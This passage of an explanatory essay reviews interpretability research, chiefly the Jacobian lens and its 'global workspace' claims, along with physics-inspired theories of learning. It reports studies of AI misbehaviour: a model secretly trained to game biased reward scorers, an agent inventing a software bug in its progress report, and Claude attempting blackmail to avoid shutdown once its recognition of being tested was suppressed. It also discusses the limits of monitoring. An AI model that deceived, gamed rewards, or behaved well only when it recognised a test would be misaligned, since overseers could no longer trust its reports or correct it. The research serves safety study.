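### Words a model is ready to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), which Anthropic published in July 2026, combines the two strategies. Like Zou and colleagues, Gurnee and colleagues look for directions in the whole activation vector. But they calculate the directions from the model's wiring and get one for every token in its vocabulary, so they don't have to choose a concept first.

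Gurnee and colleagues measured how a small change in the model's running total of block outputs at layer $\ell$ affects the final layer, at the same token $t$ and at every later token $t'$, and averaged the result over a thousand prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

Multiplying an activation vector by $J_\ell$, and then by the weights that the model uses to choose its next token, gives a score for each token. The highest-scoring tokens are the words that the activations make the model more likely to say, now or later. Gurnee and colleagues call this method the Jacobian lens. They use the term J-space for the set of activations that can be built from a few of the lens's word directions, usually 25 at most.

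Averaging removes effects specific to one context, but it can also hide real ones. In the counting network, with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, the output rises with $x_1$ in half of the cases and falls in the other half. The average slope is zero, so a lens on the inputs would show no effect, although the inputs determine the output. The slopes from the hidden layer to the output are always 1 and −2, so averaging them loses nothing. Gurnee and colleagues get mostly unreadable lists from the first third of a model's layers, and they can't tell whether those layers contain no words of the kind the lens is meant to detect or the lens fails there.

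In the middle layers, the lists often include intermediate steps that never appear in the text. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and "spider" appears on the list. Swapping the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations changed the answer to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the intended new answer 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

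They also tested whether different parts of the model use the same direction. One swap of "France" for "China" changed the capital, the language and the continent that the model gave. But in 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 swaps ranked the expected answer first, rising to 101 at double strength. Swaps of number words worked poorly, either because the model handles small numbers in some other way or because its directions for them don't line up with single words.

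The most useful result for comparing strategies came from Gurnee and colleagues, who split ordinary concept vectors in two. They computed a direction for each concept from average activations, much as in representation engineering, and separated it into the part that word directions can rebuild and the remainder. In one experiment the model had to name an item it had thought of, and in the other it had to answer a two-step question.

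| What they swapped | New item among the top five reports | New answer to the two-step question |
|---|---|---|
| Word direction alone | 88% | 60% |
| Word-aligned part of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| The rest of the vector | 5% | 28% |
| The rest, with the word-aligned part held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The word-aligned part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the vectors' variance in the first experiment and typically 10% to 15% in the second. Most of a concept vector therefore reflects information that has little direct effect on the model's reports or conclusions. This may help explain why directions that detect a concept well often steer the model poorly, though Gurnee and colleagues didn't test that.

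Other uses of the same information seem to bypass the J-space. When "Spanish" was swapped for "French" while the model processed a Spanish passage, the model said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author in that language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue. Removing the ten strongest word directions at each token, across a wide band of layers, brought accuracy on two-step questions close to zero but left sentiment classification and multiple-choice tests almost unaffected. Gurnee and colleagues describe this as a difference between flexible and automatic processing. They can't yet predict which kind a new task will need, so "automatic" is partly a label for whatever the model can still do after the directions are removed.

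### What the borrowed term adds

The name "global workspace" comes from a theory of consciousness that the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. According to the theory, the brain has many specialised processors working in parallel, and we become conscious of something when it enters a shared workspace of limited capacity that all the processors can read. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop a neural version of the theory, in which content enters the workspace by ignition, a sudden, self-amplifying change that happens either fully or not at all.

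The borrowed theory suggested experiments that a list of words would not. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, pointed out that an early draft of the study had not demonstrated ignition, and proposed presenting inputs of graded strength. In the published version, Gurnee and colleagues ran such a test by mixing the embeddings of two country names in varying proportions and placing the mixture in ordinary sentences. In the early layers, the activations changed smoothly with the proportions. From a little over a third of the way through the model, they stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them as the proportions changed.

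That matches the prediction, but it is weak evidence for a workspace in particular, because the whole activation vector showed the switch too, and the part along the word directions became sharp only somewhat sooner. Gurnee and colleagues also note that Janiak and colleagues had already found stable regions with abrupt boundaries in the middle layers without using any theory of consciousness.

Another prediction concerned capacity. About 25 word directions are active at a time, far more than the three or four items people can usually hold in mind, but many of these words belong to the same idea. When the model read a long list of unrelated words, only about six were detectable at any point, and only one or two in any single layer. When it read a list of animals, nearly the whole category was detectable after a few items, including animals the model hadn't reached yet.

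Other parts of the theory fit less well. Dehaene and Naccache expect workspace neurons in the brain to be a distinct type with long-range connections, while the J-space uses the same units as everything else in the model. The brain's workspace also sustains its contents through feedback loops, which a transformer lacks within a single pass, although it can read back the words it has written.

Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller and colleagues, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, set out what the term presumes in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They distinguish three claims of increasing strength:

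- Some representations are available for report and reasoning.
- These representations form a single connected stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters and what it affects.
- The stream connects specialised modules and broadcasts to all of them, as the theory says.

They find strong evidence for the first claim and suggestive evidence for the second, but no demonstration of the modules the third requires. They also see a risk of circularity. The lens picks out directions that influence future words, so one should expect those directions to be unusually influential even if each works through a separate mechanism.

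The distinction seems right, and most of the practical results depend only on the first claim. Swapping "spider" for "ant" works equally well whether or not the two words belong to a workspace. The stronger claims would matter for judging whether a list of words is complete, because a single stream with a controlled entrance would suggest that little of importance happens outside it. No one has yet found the mechanism that controls what enters the J-space.

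The word also invites conclusions about experience that the measurements can't support. Gurnee and colleagues limit their claims to function, and Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explanation that reproduces a small example on an open model, finds no demonstration that Claude has or lacks subjective experiences. Using the lens doesn't require settling that question. In a commentary, Nanda independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model, so the evidence doesn't come only from Anthropic's tests of its own systems.

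### Prediction, explanation, intervention and guarantees

Top-down methods have an advantage for prediction because they take little effort to apply to new text. A developer can run a probe for harmful requests on every conversation, whereas each attribution graph covers one prompt and takes a person time to interpret. The Jacobian lens is also easy to apply, and it can reveal things nobody was looking for. Gurnee and colleagues applied it to a model that other researchers had secretly trained to please biased scoring systems. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in the lens's lists for this model even when someone asked it to multiply 17 by 23, but never in the lists for a model without that training. However, the researchers knew which words to count, and an auditor who didn't would have to notice them among many others.

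A riskier prediction of the workspace account is that changing what a model would say if interrupted should also change how it acts when nobody interrupts it. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to write an ethical reflection when someone paused a task and asked for one. They then showed it transcripts in which an agent had invented a software bug, and asked it for a progress report but not a reflection. The training lowered the model's average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing 176 word directions related to ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22, but had no effect on the model without this training. On a second test of deception, removing such directions reversed only part of the improvement, so the account doesn't explain all of the training's effects.

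When they work, attribution graphs explain more than the other methods. A direction for Texas can show that the model represents the state, and a swap can show that the answer depends on that representation. Only the graph shows which features activated Texas and how it combined with the request for a capital. The lens shows the order in which some steps appear, but not how "spider", "legs" and "eight" are related.

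Judging by the steering scores, a good prompt works better if the aim is only to change what a model writes. Interventions on activations are more useful for finding out what a behaviour depends on. In one safety test, Sonnet 4.5 reads emails revealing that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down. In 180 runs it never attempted blackmail, and in 71% of them it said the situation was a test. After Gurnee and colleagues removed directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", it mentioned a test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13%. The good behaviour therefore depended partly on recognising the test. A tester could not have established this from the original answers alone.

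None of these methods is guaranteed to work. An attribution graph holds for one prompt and includes error terms that nobody can interpret. A direction is an average over chosen examples and may fail on inputs unlike them. Gurnee and colleagues decline to claim that monitoring the J-space would be enough to catch a dangerous plan, because a plan may have no single-word name and a well-practised behaviour may bypass the J-space altogether. They found a harmless example of such a bypass in how Claude continues a text with lines of fixed width. Claude tracks the number of characters and breaks the line in about the right place, yet no number appears on the list.

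## Proposals for a theory that joins physics, neuroscience and computer science

The methods in these cases come from several disciplines, and researchers mostly used them one at a time. Three groups have proposed ways to combine them. In one proposal, He and colleagues would organise research by Marr's levels. In another, Simon and colleagues would build a physics of training. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes adapting a technique that physicists use to get from a detailed description to a coarse one. All three proposals rely on the idea that a large system can follow laws that nobody would guess from its parts.

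### "More is different"

The physicist Philip Anderson made the standard case for this idea in *More Is Different* (1972). He accepted that everything obeys the laws of elementary particles but denied that anyone could start from those laws and work out the rest of science. Large collections of particles behave in new ways, and describing them requires new concepts.

One of his examples concerns mirror images. The laws that matter for chemistry don't favour left over right. In a molecule of ammonia, the nitrogen atom flips between two mirror-image positions billions of times a second, so the molecule as a whole favours neither. A sugar molecule is too big to flip and stays in one form. Which form it has depends on how it was made, so a chemist can't deduce it from the laws. (Similarly, only the course of training decides between the counting network and the difference network.)

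Anderson's argument shows that a higher level may need its own laws, but not that every system has useful ones, or which quantities those laws would relate. The paper by He and colleagues cites Anderson for a stronger claim, that lower-level descriptions reveal little about how a network behaves. This claim is hard to reconcile with the finding that about 200 neurons reproduce a language model's choice between "is" and "are".

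Their example is a flock of birds. They say nobody could discover the rule "steer to the average heading of your neighbours" by studying an individual bird, which is true if the bird is alone. But Craig Reynolds, whose 1987 simulation they cite, produced realistic flocks by giving each simulated bird that rule and two others. The flock can therefore be explained in terms of individual birds, if they are observed among other birds.

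### Deception at three levels

He and colleagues want every study to state which of Marr's levels it addresses, and want findings at one level to narrow the search at the others. One of their examples from neuroscience is how people locate sounds. Experiments on listeners in the 1930s established that the tiny difference in when a sound reaches each ear matters for locating it. In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress proposed a mechanism that could measure this difference, in which slow nerve fibres delay the signals and a cell's position in an array represents the time difference. His proposal gave anatomists and physiologists a specific mechanism to look for.

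Their example for AI is deception. At the computational level, researchers would first define deception. They would then measure how often models deceive while varying the prompts, the training data and the architecture, and try to predict when a given model will do so.

The algorithmic level concerns how a model deceives. Researchers would look for layers whose activations separate deceptive answers from honest ones, and trace how a trigger in the prompt moves the activations from one group to the other. They would also check whether all kinds of deception rely on one procedure or several.

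At the level of implementation, researchers would trace the circuits that track the facts, the model's goals and the user's beliefs. A double dissociation would be good evidence that two of these circuits are separate. For example, silencing one set of units would make the model lose track of the facts but not of the user's beliefs, and silencing another set would do the reverse.

They observe that most interpretability research has focused on implementation and relatively neglected the computational level. Work on honesty directions suggests why this matters. Zou and colleagues tested their honesty direction on common misconceptions, but this test doesn't distinguish deception from error, since a model that repeats a misconception may simply be wrong. A definition of deception at the computational level might require that the model gives the right answer when it has no reason to mislead,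 which would change the examples used to find the direction. Findings about a model's internals can also constrain the computational level. If a small model turned out to have nothing that tracks what the user believes, a definition of deception that requires such tracking would exclude that model.

He et al. describe this programme without carrying it out. Their best evidence from AI for studying behaviour first is an experiment by Geirhos et al. (2018), who tested image networks on pictures with mismatched shape and texture, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. The networks relied more on texture than on shape. Geirhos et al. used this result to design training that reduced the bias, without needing to trace a circuit.

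The same example shows a weakness in the scheme. One can say that people and these networks perform the same task, recognising objects, by different algorithms, or that the networks perform a different task, recognising textures, which puts the difference at the computational level. He and colleagues accept that either choice may be justified. Two teams could then agree on every measurement and still disagree about the level of the finding, so a label like "computational" is only useful if a team also says what it takes the task to be.

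### A mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues start from training instead of behaviour. Mechanics is the study of how forces move objects, and they propose the name "learning mechanics" for a theory of how gradients move a network's weights. They offer five lines of evidence that such a theory is emerging, and compare each with a practice in physics:

| Evidence | Example in deep learning | Counterpart in physics |
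|---|---|---|
| Cases one can solve exactly | Linear networks | The hydrogen atom |
| Limits that simplify | Infinitely wide layers | A gas with unlimited particles |
| Simple laws found by experiment | Scaling laws | Kepler's and Ohm's laws |
| Settings whose effects one can separate out | Doubling both the learning rate and the batch size gives nearly the same training in half the steps | The number that predicts whether flow in a pipe will be turbulent |
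| Behaviour shared by different systems | Image generators with different architectures turn the same noise into nearly the same picture | Different materials that behave alike at a phase transition |

The edge of stability is a law that shows how experiment and theory can be combined. It concerns sharpness, the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most. In 2021, Jeremy Cohen, one of the group, and other colleagues reported that when each training step uses the whole training set, sharpness rises until it reaches about $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, and then stays close to that value.

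The number comes from a short calculation. Near a minimum with curvature $\lambda$, the loss is roughly $\frac{1}{2}\lambda w^2$, where $w$ is the distance from the minimum. Its slope is $\lambda w$, so one step of gradient descent gives

$$w \rightarrow w - \eta\lambda w = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,w$$

With a learning rate of 0.1, the critical curvature is 20. At a curvature of 19, each step multiplies $w$ by −0.9, so the weight swings from side to side, but the swings shrink. At 21, each step multiplies it by −1.1, and the swings grow. In a real network they eventually stop growing, because large swings push the weights towards regions where the loss is less curved. Theorists have worked out this effect in detail, and the paths they predict for the weights closely match experiments. They have proved that sharpness rises in linear networks, but can't yet explain quantitatively why it rises in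 realistic ones.

Other laws follow from symmetries. For example, the rescaling used earlier to test the binned information measurements changes a ReLU neuron's weights but not the network's output. Such a symmetry implies that some quantity stays constant during training, much as symmetries in physics imply the conservation of energy and momentum. For this rescaling, the quantity is the sum of the squares of the neuron's incoming weights and bias, minus the square of its output weight. It is exactly constant only when training steps are infinitely small, but ordinary training changes it in predictable ways.

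In the counting network, this quantity is 1 for $h_1$ (1 + 1 + 0 − 1) and −1 for $h_2$ (1 + 1 + 1 − 4). In the difference network, it is 1 for both neurons. But if we multiply the weights and bias that feed the counting network's $h_2$ by 1.155 and divide its output weight by the same number, its value rises to 1 without changing what the network computes. We therefore cannot use this law alone to predict which algorithm training will reach from starting weights that give values of 1 and 1.

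### What the theory should be like

Simon and colleagues ask seven things of a finished theory:

- It should be fundamental, meaning that it starts from the equations of training and eventually explains any assumptions it makes along the way.
- It should be mathematical.
- It should make predictions that simple, repeatable measurements can check.
- It should be comprehensive, covering training, hidden representations and final weights in a single account.
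- It should be intuitive.
- It should be useful, for example by reducing the trial and error in choosing settings, guiding the design of datasets and supporting safety work.
- It should be humble, with explicit limits on where it applies.

No existing result meets all seven criteria. The rule for changing the learning rate with width probably comes closest, since it is mathematical, predictive and clearly useful, but it explains little about what a network represents. Simon and colleagues add that its derivation assumes unlimited width, so the derivation doesn't fully explain how well the rule works at the widths developers use.

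Simon and colleagues treat that gap as part of a broader conjecture, the Discretization Hypothesis. It holds that a real network is a coarse approximation of an infinite one, much as a weather forecast approximates the continuous atmosphere by dividing it into cells, with smaller cells bringing the calculation closer to the real air. It also holds that finite size saves money but makes the network perform worse. Many theorists believe something like this but haven't proved it. Simon and colleagues say a general benefit of finite size would refute the hypothesis if nobody could get that benefit by other means.

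### Physics, biology and psychology

Some sceptics object that people care about what a model does, and that a theory of weights is too detailed to address it. Simon and colleagues reply that deep learning needs study at several levels. They compare learning mechanics to physics, and mechanistic interpretability, the study of features, circuits and algorithms inside trained networks, to biology. The level they compare to psychology would cover a model's capabilities, personality and goals.

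They suggest that physics, biology and psychology correspond roughly to Marr's levels of implementation, algorithm and computation. The match is poor, because Marr's bottom level describes the parts that carry out a finished device's algorithm, while learning mechanics mostly describes how the device came about. The two proposals also differ on scaling laws, which Simon and colleagues count as part of the physics and He and colleagues list as research at the computational level.

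The comparison with physics and biology is useful mainly for describing what each field could offer the other. Interpretability researchers usually assume that features are directions in activation space and can be located in particular parts of a network, that each feature is active for only a few inputs, and that complicated mechanisms are built from simpler ones. A theory of training could predict when each assumption should hold. It could also explain why a mechanism formed, as evolution explains why an organ did.

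Interpretability in turn gives theorists specific findings to explain. After researchers found waves in networks that add modulo 113, others proved that waves give the largest margin. Interpretability researchers also discovered induction heads, parts of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. Theorists then built simplified models of how these heads form.

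So far, the exchange has contributed more to theory than to interpretability. The sparse autoencoder is the clearest case of a theoretical idea leading to a widely used tool, but that idea came from within interpretability. Greenspan and colleagues say that researchers first formed a hypothesis about superposition, then tested it in toy networks, and then built dictionaries for large models. Greenspan's group would like to repeat this sequence with an idea from physics.

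### Averaging a row of numbers

The idea is renormalisation, a family of methods for working out how the description of a system changes with the scale at which one looks. Each round has two steps. The first is coarse-graining, which replaces many detailed variables by fewer summary variables. Take a row of eight numbers:

7, 5, 6, 6, 1, 3, 2, 2

Averaging neighbouring pairs gives 6, 6, 2, 2, and averaging again gives 6, 2. This removes the small differences between neighbours but keeps the drop from left to right.

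The second step is rescaling, which changes the units so that one can compare the new description with the old. Suppose a very long row contains independent random numbers with a standard deviation of 1, an average of 0.1 and a lopsided distribution. (Skewness measures lopsidedness. Let it be 2 here, where 0 would mean none.) Averaging pairs reduces the standard deviation to 0.71, so we multiply everything by 1.41 to bring it back to 1. Repeating the two steps gives:

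| Numbers averaged into one | Average, in the new units | Skewness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 16 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 1,024 | 3.2 | 0.06 |

Physicists call a quantity relevant if it grows under this procedure, as the average does, and irrelevant if it shrinks, as the skewness does. After ten rounds the distribution is close to normal, as it would be for almost any starting shape. Physicists call it universality when systems with different details end up with the same large-scale description.

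Greenspan and colleagues want a similar procedure for networks, which would separate the features that matter at a chosen scale from those that are safe to ignore. They distinguish scales that a network learns from scales that an analyst imposes. Their main example of a learned scale is the diffusion model, an image generator that starts from noise and removes it in steps. The overall layout appears while the image is still very noisy, and fine textures come later. The designers set the noise levels, but the network learns what to represent at each one. A language model also has to track both things that last for pages, such as the topic, and things that change with every word, such as grammar.

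An analyst imposes a scale by choosing the size of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, the number of clusters, or the number of dimensions to keep. A small dictionary may have one entry for scientists where a larger one has separate entries for Einstein and Turing. Leask and colleagues advised trying several sizes and keeping whichever suits the task. Greenspan and colleagues hope for a better criterion, under which the imposed scale would be no finer than the distinctions the network has learned. Nobody yet knows how to measure those distinctions without relying on the tool that imposes the scale.

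### Which neurons are neighbours?

A more basic piece is also missing. Suppose we average the same eight numbers in different pairs, each of the first four with the number four places to its right. The averages are 4, 4, 4, 4, which no longer show the drop from left to right. Averaging was useful before only because we paired neighboring numbers.

The atoms in a magnet have obvious neighbors. The neurons in an ordinary layer have no such order, and shuffling them along with their weights doesn't change what the network computes. Greenspan and colleagues consider several substitutes for physical distance. Two words could be near each other because they are close in the text, or two inputs because the network responds to them similarly. These substitutes can conflict. For example, a pronoun may be fifty words from the name it refers to, yet the model has to treat the two together. Greenspan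 and colleagues suspect that the right scale, if there is one, combines several of these, and say that researchers will have to discover it.

The benefit would be a property called separation of scales, which means that, given the coarse features, no change to the discarded details could move a chosen measurement by more than a small amount $\epsilon$. The counting network has a trivial example. Its output is $h_1 - 2h_2$, so adding any multiple of (2, 1) to the hidden activations leaves the output unchanged, and we can discard that direction with $\epsilon = 0$ when predicting the output. But (2, 1) is also the entire difference between the hidden activations for "both on" and those for "none on". If someone later added a second output to detect "both on", it would depend on the discarded direction. This guarantee covers only the measurement chosen in advance, and for safety, knowing what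 to measure may be the hard part.

A guarantee is also difficult because many small effects can add up. Suppose an analyst discards 10,000 components, each of which can shift the output by 0.001 in either direction. Their combined effect is typically about 0.1 if they vary independently, but 10 if they all push the same way. Physicists can usually neglect the second case because nothing coordinates the atoms, but an attacker could search for an input that aligns the components. Greenspan and colleagues say in a footnote that they would ideally like a strict bound, but think a probabilistic statement is reasonably achievable. The worst-case guarantees in their title are therefore a long-term aim.

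They propose a toy model, in which networks learn synthetic data with a known hierarchy, and a general tool for real models, but leave both for future work. They also list reasons why discarding small components might damage a model's performance. The analyst may have chosen the wrong scale, cutoff or idea of relevance, or a feature that shrinks under averaging may still affect large-scale behaviour. The list helps with debugging, but it offers so many explanations for failure that it is hard to see what result would persuade anyone to give up the approach. The toy model seems the best place to look for such a result, because the right hierarchy is already known.

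### Who supports the work

The Simons Foundation, which reported on the DeepMath meeting in 2019, now funds a collaboration on the physics of learning and neural computation. Simon and colleagues name it as one of the organisations that hold the physics-of-deep-learning community together. They also name an institute for AI and fundamental interactions that the US National Science Foundation supports, and recurring meetings at physics centres in Santa Barbara, Aspen and Les Houches. Three of the 14 people who wrote the learning mechanics proposal have posts at the Flatiron Institute, which belongs to the Simons Foundation. Half of the renormalisation proposal's 12 contributors work instead at Principles of Intelligence, a US AI safety research organisation.

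### Borrowing a design and borrowing an explanation

Michael Elad's doubt that borrowed methods would be enough applies to all three proposals. According to the Simons Foundation, he also worried that the methods one could try on deep networks seemed endless.

Borrowing from physics has worked before. Quanta Magazine's *The Strange Physics That Gave Birth to AI* (2025) describes how, in 1982, John Hopfield used the physics of spin glasses, a kind of disordered magnetic material, to build a network that stores memories. Each neuron is either +1 or −1. The network's energy is minus the sum, over all pairs of neurons, of the connection between them times their two values, so it is low when the pairs agree with their connections. For example, three neurons can store the pattern +1, −1, +1 if each connection is set to the product of the two stored values it joins. The stored pattern then has an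 energy of −3. If one neuron has the wrong value, the energy is +1, so a network that always moves to lower energy corrects the mistake.

But Hopfield chose the connections so that the physics would apply. Nobody designed large language models that way, so each explanation borrowed from physics needs its own check. Huang and Deng, who set out a dictionary of terms from physics and deep learning, point out several cases where this check is missing or has failed. Researchers once used spin glass models to argue that poor local minima are rare in the loss of a large network. The argument assumes, among other things, that certain variables are independent, which nobody has verified for practical networks. Researchers also describe the randomness of training as a temperature. But thermal noise in a simple physical system is the same in every direction, while training noise depends on the direction,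 the weights and the data, so training may never reach the equilibrium that the comparison suggests.

A third entry in the dictionary shows how an analogy can pass for an explanation. Heat favours states that a system can realise in many ways, and by analogy, noise in training should favour flat minima, where many nearby weights work about equally well. Flat minima are supposed to generalise better. In the counting network, the curvature of the average loss with respect to the output weight on $h_1$ is the average of $h_1^2$, which is 1.5. Halving the weights that feed $h_1$ and doubling that output weight reduces the curvature to 0.375. The minimum is now flatter in that direction, but the network gives the same answer to every input, so it generalises no better. Huang and Deng think that measuring the whole region around a solution resolves the problem. Even so, the plain version of the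 explanation sounded convincing for reasons that had little to do with generalisation.

He and colleagues raise a similar problem with comparisons to the brain. If brains learn by local rules, as many neuroscientists think, they may develop more separate modules than networks whose error signals pass through every layer. Methods that assign functions to regions would then work better on brains than on the networks people now apply them to.

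Greenspan and colleagues say openly that they expect a rich analogy with physics, not a strict correspondence. But the analogy still needs to lead to a prediction that people wouldn't have made without knowing about renormalisation. Their clearest example is diffusion models, and researchers already knew that these models fill in broad shapes before details.

### Decades without a theory of large models

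Another doubt is that competent people have worked on the theory of neural networks for decades, and no theory yet explains a large language model. Simon and colleagues reply that the practical successes are recent and have provided new phenomena to study, that many more researchers now work on the problem, and that major sciences usually took several decades to develop. These are reasons to be patient, but they would apply equally to a field that was making no progress.

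Simon and colleagues also reply that theories of small pieces can help engineers long before anyone has a theory of the whole, and some results support this. The rule for transferring settings from small language models to large ones is strong evidence, because theorists derived it before developers relied on it. Scaling laws are weaker evidence, since researchers found them by fitting curves and theory came afterwards. Simon and colleagues also cite newer training methods motivated by theory, such as Muon. But they list as an open problem why Muon and Adam train language models better than plain gradient descent does, so a theory can suggest a good method without explaining why it works.

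Some people also wonder why humans should develop a theory if AI systems will soon understand themselves. Simon and colleagues answer that theory is already useful, that breakthroughs will probably come from people working with AI, and that overseeing AI systems safely requires a theory humans can follow. The second point is a forecast about a fast-changing field. The third is a reason to want a theory that people can understand, even if an AI system produces it.

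A successful prediction about a large model would answer the sceptics most directly. Simon and colleagues propose predicting the exponents of a scaling law from the dataset and architecture, before anyone trains the models, as a test. They say no existing framework can do this reliably in realistic settings, though recent work has begun moving in that direction.
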